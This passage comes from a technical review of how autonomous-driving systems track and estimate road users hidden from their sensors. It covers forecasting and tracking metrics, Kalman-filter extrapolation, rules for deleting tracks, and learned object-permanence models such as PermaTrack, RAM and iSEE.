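minFDE = min over *k* of ‖*x̂*ₖ(*T*) − *x*(*T*)‖

Here *x̂*ₖ(*t*) is the position at step *t* on guess *k*, *x*(*t*) is the true position and *T* is the number of steps.

These measures make a model look more accurate than it is because the scorer picks the best guess after learning the answer, which the planner can't do. Two seconds after disappearing behind the truck at 12 m/s, the car could be anywhere from 12 to 28 metres past its last observed position. Suppose two models have no information about what the driver did, and every position is equally likely. If one model spreads six guesses evenly over that stretch, the best guess will always be within 1.4 metres of the car, and off by about 0.7 metres on average. If the other assumes constant speed and makes a single guess at 24 metres, it will be off by 5 metres on average.

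The miss rate has the same weakness. *Recover to Predict* (2026) counts a miss only if even the best guess ends more than 2 metres from the true position, so the six evenly spread guesses would never miss.

Accounting for each guess's probability reduces the problem. *Recover to Predict* also reports a version of minFDE that adds a penalty based on the probability the model gave to its closest guess. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) uses a displacement error that weights each guess by its probability. If the six evenly spread guesses are equally probable, their weighted error is about 5.3 metres, which is much closer to the error the planner has to deal with.

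*Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) shows that the choice of measure can also change what researchers train a model to do. minFDE rewards several guesses packed closely around the most likely outcome, while measures based on a window around the true endpoint reward guesses spread far apart. A model tuned for one tends to do worse on the other. Knoche et al. instead train a model to estimate the whole range of outcomes and their probabilities, then select the six guesses that suit each benchmark. With this approach, a single model achieved the best results on every measure of the Waymo motion-prediction benchmark. Part of a published score can therefore reflect how well the guesses suit the benchmark.

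minADE scores only the closest of a model's predicted trajectories, which makes its forecasts look more accurate. For hidden road users, this adds to the selection effect described earlier. SparseDrive has a minADE of 0.615 metres on the unobservable group, almost the same as its 0.610 metres on the observable group, even though its mAP on the unobservable group is zero. It also scored zero there on end-to-end prediction accuracy, a forecasting measure that takes detection into account.

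### Combining misses, false objects and distance

Rahmathullah, García-Fernández and Svensson (2016), in *Generalized optimal sub-pattern assignment metric*, introduced a measure called GOSPA that adds the costs of misses, false objects and positional errors. Lower is better:

GOSPA = (Σ *d*ᵖ + (*c*ᵖ / 2) × (misses + false objects))^(1/*p*)

The sum is over matched pairs, where *d* is the distance between the two positions in a pair. The software uses the pairing that gives the lowest total. The cut-off *c* acts as a matching tolerance. If an estimate is further than *c* from the road user, counting one miss and one false object gives a lower total than pairing the two. The exponent *p* sets how much weight large errors get. With *p* = 1, the result is in metres.

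The weakness for driving is that a miss carries the same penalty as a false object. García-Fernández, Gu and colleagues (2025) let the two penalties differ in *GOSPA and T-GOSPA quasi-metrics for evaluation of multi-object tracking algorithms*, and name self-driving vehicles as a case where a miss should carry the larger one. The penalty is ρ*c*ᵖ for each false object and (1 − ρ)*c*ᵖ for each miss, where ρ is between 0 and 1.

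The table applies both versions to the ten hidden cars from earlier, with *c* = 4 metres and *p* = 1. Model C is identical to Model B except that it also reports six cars that don't exist.

| Model | Found | Missed | False | Mean error | Equal costs (ρ = 0.5) | Misses cost more (ρ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.20 m | 12.8 m | 20.0 m |
| B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 m | 9.8 m | 9.8 m |
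| C | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0.98 m | 21.8 m | 14.6 m |

B is the best model under both settings, although its mean error is much worse than A's. The order of A and C depends on ρ. If misses and false objects are weighted equally, A, which leaves out every moving car, ranks above C, which reports six false ones. If a miss weighs four times as much as a false object, C ranks above A. The right ratio depends on the situation, because a false car may only make the ego vehicle wait at a junction but could cause dangerous braking on a motorway.

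Researchers can also report GOSPA's three parts separately, which avoids choosing one ratio. Even then, missing a parked car counts as much as missing an oncoming one unless they score the two separately.

### Does the stated uncertainty match the error?

A planner can allow for a poor estimate if the model gives a realistic uncertainty with it. For example, it might avoid the whole region that has a 90% probability of containing the hidden car. But *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) warns that a region with a stated probability of 90% may not contain 90% of the true outcomes. If it contains fewer, the model is overconfident and a plan that looks safe can end in a collision. If it contains more, the model is underconfident and the vehicle may hardly move.

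The most direct check is coverage. Researchers collect many estimates with a stated 90% region and count how often the true position lies inside.

Many models express uncertainty as a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in two dimensions. It has a central estimate and a covariance matrix *P*, which describes how large the errors are likely to be in each direction. If *e* is the actual error, the normalised estimation error squared (NEES) is

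NEES = *e*ᵀ *P*⁻¹ *e*

If the errors along and across the lane are independent, the normalised estimation error squared (NEES) is calculated by dividing each error by its stated standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them. For example, if the model gives standard deviations of 2 metres along the lane and 0.5 metres across it, and the car is 5 metres further along and 0.5 metres to the side of its estimated position, the NEES is (5/2)² + (0.5/0.5)² = 7.25.

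In *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) explain that these values follow a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom if the predicted two-dimensional Gaussian is correct. They should average 2, with 90% below 4.61 and 95% below 5.99. The car in the example is therefore outside the 95% region. One such case proves little, since 5% of cases should fall outside, but if 20% did, that would show that the model is overconfident. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues note that most leading predictors of this type come without any such evaluation, and that the usual training method tends to produce regions that are too small or too large.

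The expected average of the normalized estimation error squared (NEES) equals the number of quantities being estimated. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) tracks a drone with a filter that estimates four quantities, so the NEES should average 4. It averaged 23.29, so the stated variance was about six times too small. No single setting for the measurement noise could correct this, because the filter's model left out some features of the errors. Other papers, such as *Probe Sets for Nonlinear Kalman Filtering* (2026), divide the NEES by the number of quantities, so the target is always 1.

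A good average NEES can also be misleading, because errors can cancel out. A model whose regions are much too large for parked cars and too small for moving ones can still average exactly 2. *CoCo-InEKF* (2026), which estimates the motion of robots, instead reports the share of time steps with a NEES inside the expected 95% range. For hidden road users, evaluators should also test each band of occlusion duration separately, since a region that is realistic after one second may be far too small after five.

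The normalised estimation error squared (NEES) requires the true position, which is hard to obtain for a hidden road user. A related test, the normalised innovation squared, compares the predicted measurement with the next real one, so it needs neither ground truth nor a reconstructed label. It cannot be applied during the occlusion, but when a car comes out from behind a truck, the test can compare its measured position with the model's last estimate. The result covers only road users that reappear, and only the end of the gap.

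Researchers can also correct the regions afterwards with conformal prediction, which sets each region's size from past errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) does this separately for each prediction horizon. For a car hidden for four seconds, one could collect the errors from 99 earlier four-second cases and sort them. The 90th smallest error then becomes the radius of the 90% region. This works on average for cases similar to those collected, but it can fail for a subgroup such as turning cyclists. If the errors are measured against extrapolated labels, faults in those labels carry over to the region. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues object that the method needs extra data and doesn't improve the model's own estimate of uncertainty.

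Coverage also has to be reported with the size of the region, because a 90% region as large as the whole junction would easily pass the coverage test.

These tests don't apply directly to BeyondSight, because Papais and colleagues state that its internal representations are not calibrated probability distributions. One could still test its confidence scores by checking whether about 70% of the hypotheses with a confidence of 0.7 match a real road user.

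### What a useful report contains

A useful report would give separate results for different kinds of cases, because a single score for all hidden road users is of little help to an ego vehicle waiting to turn. One line, for example, could cover moving cars that have been hidden for two to four seconds within 30 metres of the ego vehicle. It would give the number of cases, the share the model missed, false hypotheses per minute of driving, and the median and 90th-percentile errors in metres along and across the lane. If the model outputs uncertainty estimates, the line would also give the coverage and size of its 90% regions. Cyclists, pedestrians, parked vehicles, turning vehicles, other distances and longer occlusions would have their own lines.

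Papais and colleagues report mAP, recall and false discovery rate by occlusion duration, but they do not combine duration with class, motion or distance. Their figures therefore do not separate parked cars from moving ones.

Dividing the results this finely leaves few cases in each group. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 annotated frames, but they come from only 150 scenes (*Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, 2026). A car hidden for four seconds contributes eight reference positions, but an error in the first is likely to carry over into the rest, so they provide much less evidence than eight independent tests. Wang, Yang and colleagues address a similar problem by resampling whole drivers instead of single trips when they calculate margins of error. Resampling whole scenes would do the same for nuScenes, but the margins would probably be very wide for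 a small group such as turning cyclists hidden for more than four seconds.

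## How far does simple motion extrapolation get?

The simplest way to estimate a hidden car's current position is to extrapolate from its last known position at its last known velocity. This needs no training data and very little computing power, so a learned model has to be more accurate to justify the data and computation it requires. Extrapolation can stay within a couple of metres for several seconds if the driver holds a steady speed, but it can be more than 20 metres off after four seconds if the driver brakes while hidden.

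### The predict and update steps

Most trackers extrapolate with a Kalman filter, a method from 1960. The filter keeps a running estimate of an object's position and velocity, with the uncertainty of each, and alternates between two steps.

The predict step moves the position forward by the velocity times the elapsed time and, in the simplest version, leaves the velocity unchanged. It also increases the uncertainty, because the driver may have accelerated or steered in the meantime.

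The update step moves the predicted position part of the way towards a new detection. The fraction, called the gain, depends on how reliable each of the two is:

gain = predicted variance / (predicted variance + measurement variance)

For example, the filter might predict that a car is 20 metres along the road, with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres, while a detector with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres puts it at 20.5 metres. The variances are the squares of these standard deviations, so the gain is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04) = 0.8. The new estimate is 20.4 metres, and its standard deviation falls to 0.18 metres. Because the detector puts the car further along than predicted, the filter also raises its estimate of the speed. It can therefore estimate velocity from a detector that reports only positions. *A simple derivation of the Kalman filter* (2026) illustrates this with a small numerical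 example.

That paper calls the result of the predict step the "no-data" estimate. While the truck hides the car, the filter gets no detections and can only repeat the predict step, so the estimated position moves in a straight line at constant speed.

### How fast the error grows

Along one direction, the variance of the position after *t* seconds without an update is

σ²(*t*) = σₓ² + σᵥ²*t*² + *qt*³/3

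Here σₓ and σᵥ are the standard deviations of the position and speed when the sensors last detected the car. The first term stays constant. The second grows because an error in the starting speed takes the estimate further off every second. The third covers speed changes that happen out of sight, and *q* sets how large they tend to be. A change at time *s* has *t* − *s* seconds left to affect the position, and adding up *q*(*t* − *s*)² over the whole occlusion gives *qt*³/3. (The formula treats the initial errors in position and speed as independent. In a real filter they are usually correlated, which adds a further term.)

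With σₓ = 0.3 m, σᵥ = 0.5 m/s and *q* = 1 m²/s³, the standard deviation of the predicted position is 1.9 metres after two seconds and 5.0 metres after four. At four seconds, the *q* term accounts for 21.3 of the 25.4 m² of variance, so a better sensor would barely help. These values seem reasonable for city traffic because they put 90% of errors within about 8.3 metres after four seconds, close to the matching allowance of at least 7.8 metres that Papais and colleagues fitted for a car last observed at 10 m/s.

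An average like this doesn't show the error when a driver does something different. The table is for a car last observed at 10 m/s. The third column shows the error if the car starts braking at 3 m/s² as soon as it disappears. The last column shows the sideways error if the car holds its speed but the estimated heading is 5 degrees off.

| Time hidden | Standard deviation from the formula | Error if the car brakes | Sideways error from 5° of heading |
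|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.8 m | 1.5 m | 0.9 m |
| 2 s | 1.9 m | 6.0 m | 1.7 m |
| 3 s | 3.4 m | 13.5 m | 2.6 m |
| 4 s | 5.0 m | 23.3 m | 3.5 m |

After two seconds the braking car has travelled 14 metres, but the estimate puts it at 20. The car stops after 3.3 seconds, 16.7 metres past its last observed position, while the estimated position continues to 40 metres. If the ego vehicle's path crosses the lane at the 30-metre mark, the estimate places the car beyond the crossing point when it is standing 13 metres short of it and may set off again.

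The stated uncertainty is too small for this case. At two seconds the braking error already exceeds three standard deviations. A Gaussian filter with these settings gives that a probability of about one in 500, even though drivers routinely brake like this at junctions. Raising *q* to about 6 would bring the four-second error within two standard deviations, but the standard deviation would then be almost 12 metres for every car, including those that hold their speed. A single bell curve centred on the constant-speed position poorly describes drivers who mostly either carry on or stop.

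The heading error alone moves the estimate a full lane sideways in four seconds. A bend in the road causes a similar sideways error, because a straight-line estimate doesn't account for the road's curvature. Over 40 metres, a bend with a radius of 100 metres curves about 8 metres away from a straight line.

Pedestrians are slower, so the same method makes smaller errors in metres. If someone walking at 1.4 m/s stops the moment they disappear, the estimate will be off by 5.6 metres after four seconds, which is still enough to place them on the wrong side of a lane.

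### Errors in the last velocity

*RobMOT* (Nagy, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) found that the estimated positions of hidden parked cars can drift. It traced this to the detector, whose boxes jitter around an object's true position, which the filter treats as motion. For the five lidar detectors tested, the jitter had a standard deviation of roughly 13 to 20 centimetres along one axis. Two boxes a tenth of a second apart, each 13 centimetres off in opposite directions, make a parked car appear to move at 2.6 m/s. The filter averages most of this out, but a leftover error of 0.5 m/s still shifts the estimated position by 2 metres in a four-second occlusion.

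They correct for this by measuring the trembling for each detector and adding its variance to the measurement variance, so that the filter reacts less to any single box. This raised the accuracy of the predicted positions by 2.4 to 4.8 points on HOTA, a tracking score out of 100 that combines detection and identity. The test covers all predictions made just before an update, most of which look only one frame ahead, so it is indirect evidence about long occlusions.

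A car's motion is harder to extrapolate when the sensors detect it only briefly before it disappears. AB3DMOT, a deliberately simple tracker from Weng, Wang and colleagues' *3D Multi-Object Tracking* (2019), starts every new track at zero velocity and uses later detections to estimate the real velocity. If the car is occluded after a few frames, the estimate may still be well below its actual speed.

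AB3DMOT also does not correct for the ego vehicle's own motion, so its filter includes that motion in each object's estimated velocity. If the ego vehicle drives at 10 m/s towards a parked car, the filter tracks the car as approaching at 10 m/s. If a van then hides the parked car and the ego vehicle brakes at 3 m/s², the filter keeps predicting an approach at 10 m/s, and after two seconds the predicted position is 6 metres too close. Later trackers commonly avoid this error by storing positions in fixed world coordinates.

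A filter can also carry the last acceleration forward. For a car that was already braking at 3 m/s² when it disappeared, this gives exactly the right position until the car stops. Without a limit, the predicted car then reverses, and after six seconds the estimate is only 6 metres past the last observed position, although the car stopped at 16.7 metres. Acceleration is also hard to measure, and an error of 0.5 m/s² causes a position error of 4 metres after four seconds. *Lightweight 3D LiDAR-Based UAV Tracking* (2026), which follows one drone from another, restarts the track from the next valid detection after a set number of missed steps, because unlimited extrapolation of the acceleration made a standard filter diverge. Nagy and colleagues also use a constant-acceleration filter and acknowledge that it doesn't suit vehicles that keep adjusting to traffic.

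### When to delete a track

A tracker that never deletes tracks accumulates ghosts, which are tracks that match no real road user. Some ghosts begin as false detections, and others as real cars that turned into a side street while hidden from the sensors. Deleting tracks early removes ghosts quickly but also loses hidden road users, and the three common deletion rules make this trade-off differently.

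The oldest rule deletes a track after a set number of missed frames. AB3DMOT keeps an unmatched track for two frames. At KITTI's ten frames per second, that is 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 10 m/s moves 2 metres. In a system that runs at two frames per second, it would be a full second. Weng and colleagues compared limits of one, two and three frames on cars in the KITTI validation recordings. Misses fell from 964 with one frame to 788 with two and 775 with three, while false reports went from 380 to 365 to 503. The third frame avoided 13 misses and added 138 false reports, so deleting the track after two frames makes sense on a benchmark that weights the two errors equally. Most of the misses avoided by keeping tracks longer were presumably brief detector failures, so these results are weak evidence about a car hidden for four seconds.

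*Immortal Tracker* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) takes the opposite approach and never deletes a track. Its aim is to reduce identity switches, in which a tracker gives a new identity to a car it was already tracking. On the Waymo validation set, the widely used CenterPoint tracker made 2,891 such switches for vehicles, 2,890 of them because it had deleted the old track too early. Immortal Tracker made 114. A control version that used the same filter and matching method but deleted tracks after two frames had a mismatch rate of 0.25%, against 0.01% for Immortal Tracker, so nearly all the improvement came from keeping the tracks. Keeping them for 50 frames, or five seconds, gave most of the benefit. On the nuScenes validation set, the gain over the control was smaller, with 385 switches instead of 519.

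This is good evidence that constant-velocity predictions are accurate enough to recognise most cars when they reappear, and it gives a rough bound on the error. On the Waymo data, Immortal Tracker accepts a match if the predicted and detected boxes overlap by at least 10% of their combined volume. Two boxes 4.5 metres long in the same lane can therefore be up to 3.7 metres apart, measured centre to centre. When Wang and colleagues required 50% overlap, which allows 1.5 metres, the mismatch rate rose to 0.39%, though some of that increase probably comes from cars that were visible throughout.

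However, Immortal Tracker outputs only tracks that match a detection in the current frame, so the planner never receives the positions of hidden cars, and the false tracks it retains never count as false reports. Its miss rate for vehicles was 33.4%, nearly the same as the control version's 33.5%. The recordings also last only 20 seconds. If the detector produced one convincing false track a minute, a tracker that never deleted tracks would hold 60 false ones after an hour's drive, and reporting them all would make its output useless.

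Nagy and colleagues delete a track when the uncertainty of its position exceeds 4 metres in either direction. They argue against deleting tracks after a fixed number of frames without a detection, because a limit long enough to keep hidden cars would also keep false tracks. A false track is usually based on a few scattered detections, so its uncertainty grows quickly, whereas a car that the sensors tracked well should last longer.

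The variance formula shows how far this works. With the values used above, the variance after 3.4 seconds is

0.3² + 0.5² × 3.4² + 3.4³/3 = 0.09 + 2.89 + 13.10 = 16.1 m²

which is a standard deviation of 4 metres, so the tracker deletes the car after about 3.4 seconds. A track whose speed is known only to within 2 m/s reaches the limit after 1.9 seconds. The rule does separate the two. But even with a perfectly measured position and speed, the *q* term alone reaches 16 m² after 3.6 seconds. For well-observed cars the limit therefore acts much like a timer, with *q* setting the time. Reducing *q* to 0.1 for a parked car would extend it to about six seconds.

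The published limit is also ambiguous because Nagy and colleagues state it in metres but apply it to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, whose entries are variances in square metres. If the limit applies to the variance, 4 m² is a standard deviation of 2 metres, and the tracker would drop the example car after about two seconds. Their system kept tracking a car for roughly 50 frames behind a building, about five seconds at KITTI's frame rate, so its noise settings must be lower than the ones in this example.

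The table compares the rules for two tracks. The RobMOT times come from the worked example.

| Rule | Car hidden for 4 s at a steady speed | Ghost from a few false detections |
|---|---|---|
| Two missed frames (AB3DMOT, at 10 frames/s) | deleted after 0.2 s | deleted after 0.2 s |
| Never delete (Immortal Tracker) | kept, but not reported | kept, but not reported |
| Uncertainty above 4 m (RobMOT) | deleted after about 3.4 s | deleted after about 1.9 s |

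Trackers can combine these rules. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends letting an unmatched track "coast" on its motion model while its uncertainty rises and its survival score falls. The tracker deletes the track when the score gets too low or after a maximum time, which engineers adjust to the driving environment. It makes sense to set a longer limit at a junction than on a motorway, where ghost tracks are more dangerous.

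### Long vehicle occlusions: Galceran and colleagues, 2015

*Augmented Vehicle Tracking under Occlusions for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving* (Galceran, Olson and Eustice, 2015) presents a method for tracking vehicles through occlusions far longer than ordinary trackers could handle. It replaces straight-line extrapolation with a model of how people drive. When the tracker loses a car, the method starts from the last estimate and simulates the car following its lane on a stored road map, adjusting its speed to any vehicle in front. Where the car could go more than one way, such as at a fork or on a road with several lanes, the method creates one hypothesis for each option and weights them equally, because nothing observed during the occlusion favours any of them.

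When a car comes into view, the method compares it with every stored hypothesis using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the closest hypothesis is similar enough, the car keeps its old identity. In a simulated motorway scene, the method correctly matched a car that had changed lanes while hidden, because one of its three hypotheses was in the new lane.

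In another simulation, which closely resembles the left-turn problem, an ego vehicle was waiting to turn left at a T-junction while a large vehicle hid an oncoming car. With an ordinary tracker, the ego vehicle treated the road as clear and turned, forcing the oncoming car to brake abruptly. When the ego vehicle kept the hidden car in its model, it waited.

To test the method on real traffic, Galceran and colleagues took 32 recorded vehicle tracks lasting 13 to 38 seconds, deleted the middle 60% of each, and compared the method's estimates with the deleted positions. The average error was still below 6 metres after 20 seconds. The standard tracker on the same vehicle lost objects less than a second after an occlusion began.

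An error of 6 metres after 20 seconds means an average speed error of only 0.3 m/s. The variance formula with *q* = 1 predicts a standard deviation of more than 50 metres by then. Drivers tend to return to the normal speed for the road, which limits how far their speeds drift, so a value of *q* that fits the first few seconds greatly overestimates the uncertainty over long gaps.

The test still favoured the method, because every vehicle in the recordings followed its lane and none turned off. Only tracks longer than 33 seconds can contain a 20-second gap, so the figure at 20 seconds is based on only a fraction of the 32. The reference positions came from the tracker itself. The method was also not compared with plain constant velocity, so we can't tell how much the lane model contributed.

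Galceran and colleagues considered an error of 6 metres small enough to match cars correctly after typical occlusions. But they also simulated nine vehicles in dense traffic, with random errors along the road and 5,000 trials for each error size. Matching got noticeably worse once the standard deviation passed about 3 metres, and at 6 metres one match in five was wrong.

### Hidden people as a forecasting problem: Khurana and colleagues, 2021

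DeepSORT is one of the trackers that predict hidden people's positions without reporting them. Khurana and colleagues tested what happens if it reports these predictions, using video from a single camera. The tracker uses a constant-velocity Kalman filter and, in their set-up, deletes a track after 30 missed frames.

The evaluation scored only people who were less than 10% visible. A method could give five guesses for each person, and only the best one counted. With DeepSORT's normal output, recall was 17.7% and precision 71.9%. Reporting the raw predictions raised recall to 30.2% but cut precision to 29.5%. The F1 score rose only slightly, from 28.4 to 29.8.

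Three additions made the predictions useful. Correcting for the camera's own movement raised F1 to 32.2. Removing predictions in places the camera could see clearly raised it to 35.7, mainly by improving precision. Adjusting the filter's uncertainty to the person's distance from the camera raised it to 39.8. With one guess per person instead of five, the whole method raised F1 only from 20.1 to 26.7, so part of the gain came from spreading the guesses better.

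Khurana and colleagues also replaced the constant-velocity forecast with two learned forecasters, Social GAN and STGAT, which scored 36.0 and 36.4. Both did worse than constant velocity, which shows that a learned model is not always better, but the test was narrow. The occlusions were mostly short, and people walk fairly steadily over short periods. The learned forecasters also relied on positions from a rough depth estimate, and both date from 2019 or earlier. The study measured overlap between boxes in the image, so it gives no error in metres.

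Another test in the same study used perfect tracks of the visible people and joined the two ends of each gap with a straight line, which gave an F1 of 87.3 on hidden people. People evidently moved in nearly straight lines over these gaps, and most of the difficulty lay in detecting and tracking them before they disappeared. An ego vehicle can't get the same benefit because it has only the track from before the gap.

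### Trackers in 2026

Predicting a hidden object's motion without measurements is still standard. *Tracking the Unseen* (2026) presents a tracker designed for full and long occlusions. While an object is hidden, the tracker skips the Kalman filter's update step and predicts the object's state from the motion model alone. It also increases the noise setting, the counterpart of *q*, as the occlusion lengthens. *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026), which tracks objects in drone video, keeps an unmatched track's predicted state for a set period, then deletes it.

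*Foundation4D* (2026) uses a constant-velocity filter to build tracks from recordings made by automated vehicles. A first pass deletes unmatched tracks early to avoid mistakes, and a second pass with a longer limit joins the remaining fragments. Because it works offline, it can then use later detections to correct earlier positions.

Hernandez, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same technique in networks of fixed cameras, calling it "shadow tracking" in *Fully Distributed Multi-View 3D Tracking in Real-Time*. They warn that the predicted position can drift, so when someone reappears they compare whole trajectories instead of relying on the latest predicted point.

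*First-Frame Guided Target Propagation for Vision-Radar Beam Prediction in Crowded V2I* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed of these tests. A roadside camera follows one vehicle to aim a radio transmitter at it. When another vehicle blocks the view, the software moves the target's box forward at the filtered velocity, tracks the blocking vehicle separately, and stops updating the target's stored appearance so that it doesn't learn to follow the wrong vehicle. Across 21 occlusions, the box missed the target in 5.3% of frames, compared with 20.9% for the best of four standard trackers. The software found the vehicle again in all 19 cases where the recording continued. The motion model is about as simple as possible, so much of the advantage probably comes from handling the reappearance carefully. The camera was fixed, a person marked the target in the first frame,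 and the position errors are in pixels, so the figures don't carry over directly to a moving ego vehicle.

Papais and colleagues compare BeyondSight's scores on hidden road users only with SparseDrive's. They don't include a constant-velocity or Kalman baseline, which is the comparison that matters most for recovery. SparseDrive's mAP is zero, which is very easy to beat. More than half of the generated positions in nuScenes-Permanence belong to stationary objects, so a tracker that kept reporting the last observed position might score well. Running a Kalman filter on SparseDrive's own detections, with the same matching tolerance, would show how much the learned memory adds.

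## How do learned models keep an unseen road user in memory?

A neural network can carry information from one camera frame to the next, so it could in principle keep estimating a car's position after a truck hides it. Whether it does depends on its training, which adjusts the network to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far its output differs from the labels. If the labels cover only visible objects, reporting a hidden car increases the loss even if the position is correct.

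A common loss for a yes-or-no output is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the network gave to the labelled answer. Suppose the network gives a 90% probability that the car is still behind the truck, but the label marks that place as empty. The labelled answer then has a probability of 10%, so the loss is 2.3. If the network had given the car a probability of 10%, the loss would have been 0.1. Thousands of occlusions labelled this way train the network to drop cars as soon as they disappear, however much memory it has.

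### Labels from synthetic video

The most direct remedy is to supply labels for hidden objects. *Learning to Track with Object Permanence* (Tokmakov, Li and colleagues, 2021) does this for a tracker called PermaTrack. The tracker's memory is a grid laid over the camera image, with 256 numbers in each cell. At every frame, a gated recurrent unit blends the old grid with features from the new image in learned proportions. The network then reads object positions from the grid and classifies each object as visible or hidden. A cell can therefore keep representing a pedestrian after a passing car has covered that part of the image.

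No large real-world dataset had consistent labels for hidden objects, so the researchers used rendered videos of city driving, where the simulator supplies every object's position. They compared several kinds of label. The score is average precision for whole tracks, out of 100. A track counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half over the length of the video.

| Labels for hidden objects | Score |
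|---|---|
| None | 62.4 |
| True positions of all hidden objects | 62.2 |
| True positions, only for objects seen earlier | 65.9 |
| Constant velocity in the image, only for objects seen earlier | 65.7 |
| Constant velocity in 3D, only for objects seen earlier | 67.0 |

Labelling every hidden object did not help. Some cars are hidden from the first frame onward, and a network cannot infer where they are, so their labels act as noise. Labelling only objects that had been visible in two consecutive frames, the minimum needed to estimate velocity, removed that noise.

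The best training labels for hidden road users were positions extrapolated at constant velocity in 3D, although these are wrong whenever the road user changes speed. Tokmakov and colleagues give the example of a woman who walks behind a bus stop and stops there. Nothing in the earlier frames distinguishes her from someone who walks on, so training on true positions would give the network different answers for the same input. Extrapolated positions can be predicted from the earlier frames, but a network trained on them learns the same straight-line motion as a simple Kalman filter and makes the same large errors when a driver brakes out of sight.

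The extrapolated labels beat the filtered true positions by only 1.1 points. The test can't show which led to better estimates of hidden positions, because it scores only the visible parts of each track. It measures whether the tracker gives an object the same identity after an occlusion. PermaTrack leaves the boxes it classifies as hidden out of its output, since the benchmarks would count them as false detections, and uses them only to reconnect tracks.

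PermaTrack's comparison with ordinary extrapolation also uses a weak baseline. Adding constant-velocity motion to CenterTrack, the tracker PermaTrack builds on, raised its score from 60.3 to 61.2, well below PermaTrack's 67.0. But that version extrapolated in image coordinates, where any camera movement disturbs the prediction. A Kalman filter in fixed world coordinates would have been a stronger baseline.

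PermaTrack, trained only on rendered scenes, scored 83.3 for cars on KITTI's real video. Further training on KITTI's own labels, which leave out hidden objects, reduced this to 75.7. The researchers attribute the drop to the network unlearning how to track through occlusion. They then trained on both kinds of video together, using real clips only two frames long so that these would not contradict what the network learned about hidden objects from the rendered scenes. This raised the score to 84.7 for cars, and from 38.2 to 56.3 for people. A developer who later retrains such a model on ordinary labels could remove its ability to track hidden objects without noticing, especially if the tests cover only visible ones.

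The method also needs a lot of data. With fewer than 75 synthetic videos, labelling hidden objects brought almost no benefit.

### Learning from where the object reappears

*Object Permanence Emerges in a Random Walk along Memory* (Tokmakov, Jabri et al., 2022) keeps PermaTrack's architecture but trains without labels for hidden positions. Its method, RAM, still needs boxes and identities for visible objects. While an object is hidden, RAM spreads probability over the cells of the memory grid, and training compares this distribution with the object's position when it reappears.

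The calculation starts with all the probability in the cell where the object is visible. For each pair of consecutive frames, a table of transition probabilities *A* gives the chance of moving from each cell to each nearby one, based on how similar the contents of the two cells are. Multiplying these tables gives the distribution after *t* frames:

*X*ₜ = *X*₀ *A*₁ *A*₂ … *A*ₜ

If the object is visible at position *p*, the loss is −ln *X*ₜ(*p*). If it is hidden, there is no loss for that frame.

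Suppose the oncoming car goes behind the truck, and the network assigns a probability of 0.5 to a path on which the car drives on and 0.5 to one on which it stops. If the car then emerges at the far end at the time the first path predicts, the loss is 0.69. Raising that path's probability to 0.8 would reduce the loss to 0.22, so training shifts the network in that direction. In another recording the car emerges late, and training shifts probability toward the stopping path. Over many recordings, the probabilities should approach the frequencies with which drivers drive on or stop, without anyone labelling a hidden position.

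RAM scored 72.0 on the rendered videos and 75.7 on KITTI, while PermaTrack scored 67.0 and 70.5. A version trained on the true hidden positions scored 71.1 on the rendered videos, 0.9 points below RAM. Tokmakov and colleagues attribute this difference to allowing several possible paths. The difference is small, but it shows that labels for hidden positions are unnecessary for this kind of tracking.

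In one rendered scene, a yellow car begins to turn right just before an ambulance hides it. RAM's memory then has two peaks of probability, one for a car that completed the turn and one for a car that went straight on. An ego vehicle could use both, but RAM's tracker keeps only the most probable cell.

A model trained on reappearances learns nothing from road users that never come back into view. If a car turns into a side street while hidden behind a truck, there is no later position to compare with the model's estimate. The model may therefore learn to expect hidden cars to reappear more often than they do.

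RAM's grid also covers the image, where a hidden car can occupy the same pixels as the truck in front of it. To avoid confusing the two, training penalises any probability placed at the centre of a visible object, even though the hidden car may be there. The researchers acknowledge that a bird's-eye view would solve the problem properly because it separates the two vehicles.

### iSEE: holding appearance while position moves

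In October 2026, Paudel and colleagues removed the remaining labels with iSEE, a model that learns from video without boxes, identities or visibility labels. It divides each image into patches and represents the scene with a fixed number of slots, each a list of 64 numbers that should come to describe one object. The slots compete for patches, and each slot updates from the patches it wins. Training rewards the slots for letting a decoder reconstruct the image features, and rewards each slot for changing little from one frame to the next.

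An ordinary slot model such as SlotContrast, which iSEE builds on, updates every slot in full at every frame. When a ball rolls behind a cone, the ball's slot takes in the patches at its old location, which now show the cone, so by the time the ball reappears, its slot represents something else.

To prevent this, iSEE uses 60 of the 64 numbers for appearance and four for position, and freezes only the appearance numbers during an occlusion. To detect an occlusion, it measures how strongly the patches near each slot's last location are assigned to that slot, and divides the result by the slot's highest earlier value. The freeze starts when this ratio falls below 0.5 and ends when a similar ratio, measured over the whole image, rises above 0.9. The gap between the two thresholds keeps a brief glimpse of the object from ending the freeze too early.

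While the appearance is frozen, a small network called the walker updates the object's position. It tracks the image content at the object's last location from frame to frame and shifts the object's position by the same amount. Like RAM, the walker learns from where the object reappears. The model uses the frozen appearance to identify the object when it reappears, so the target position for training comes from the model itself.

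iSEE's recognition rate of 86% corresponds to 158 of 183 occlusions, and SlotContrast's 32% to 59. Both rates were measured on rendered LA-CATER videos with a static camera. The table shows how recognition and the position score for hidden objects changed as the researchers added each component. The position score is the share of hidden frames in which the predicted box overlaps the true one by a required amount, averaged over lenient thresholds from 10% to 30%.

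| Version | Returned to own slot | Position while hidden |
|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | 32.2% | 6.6 |
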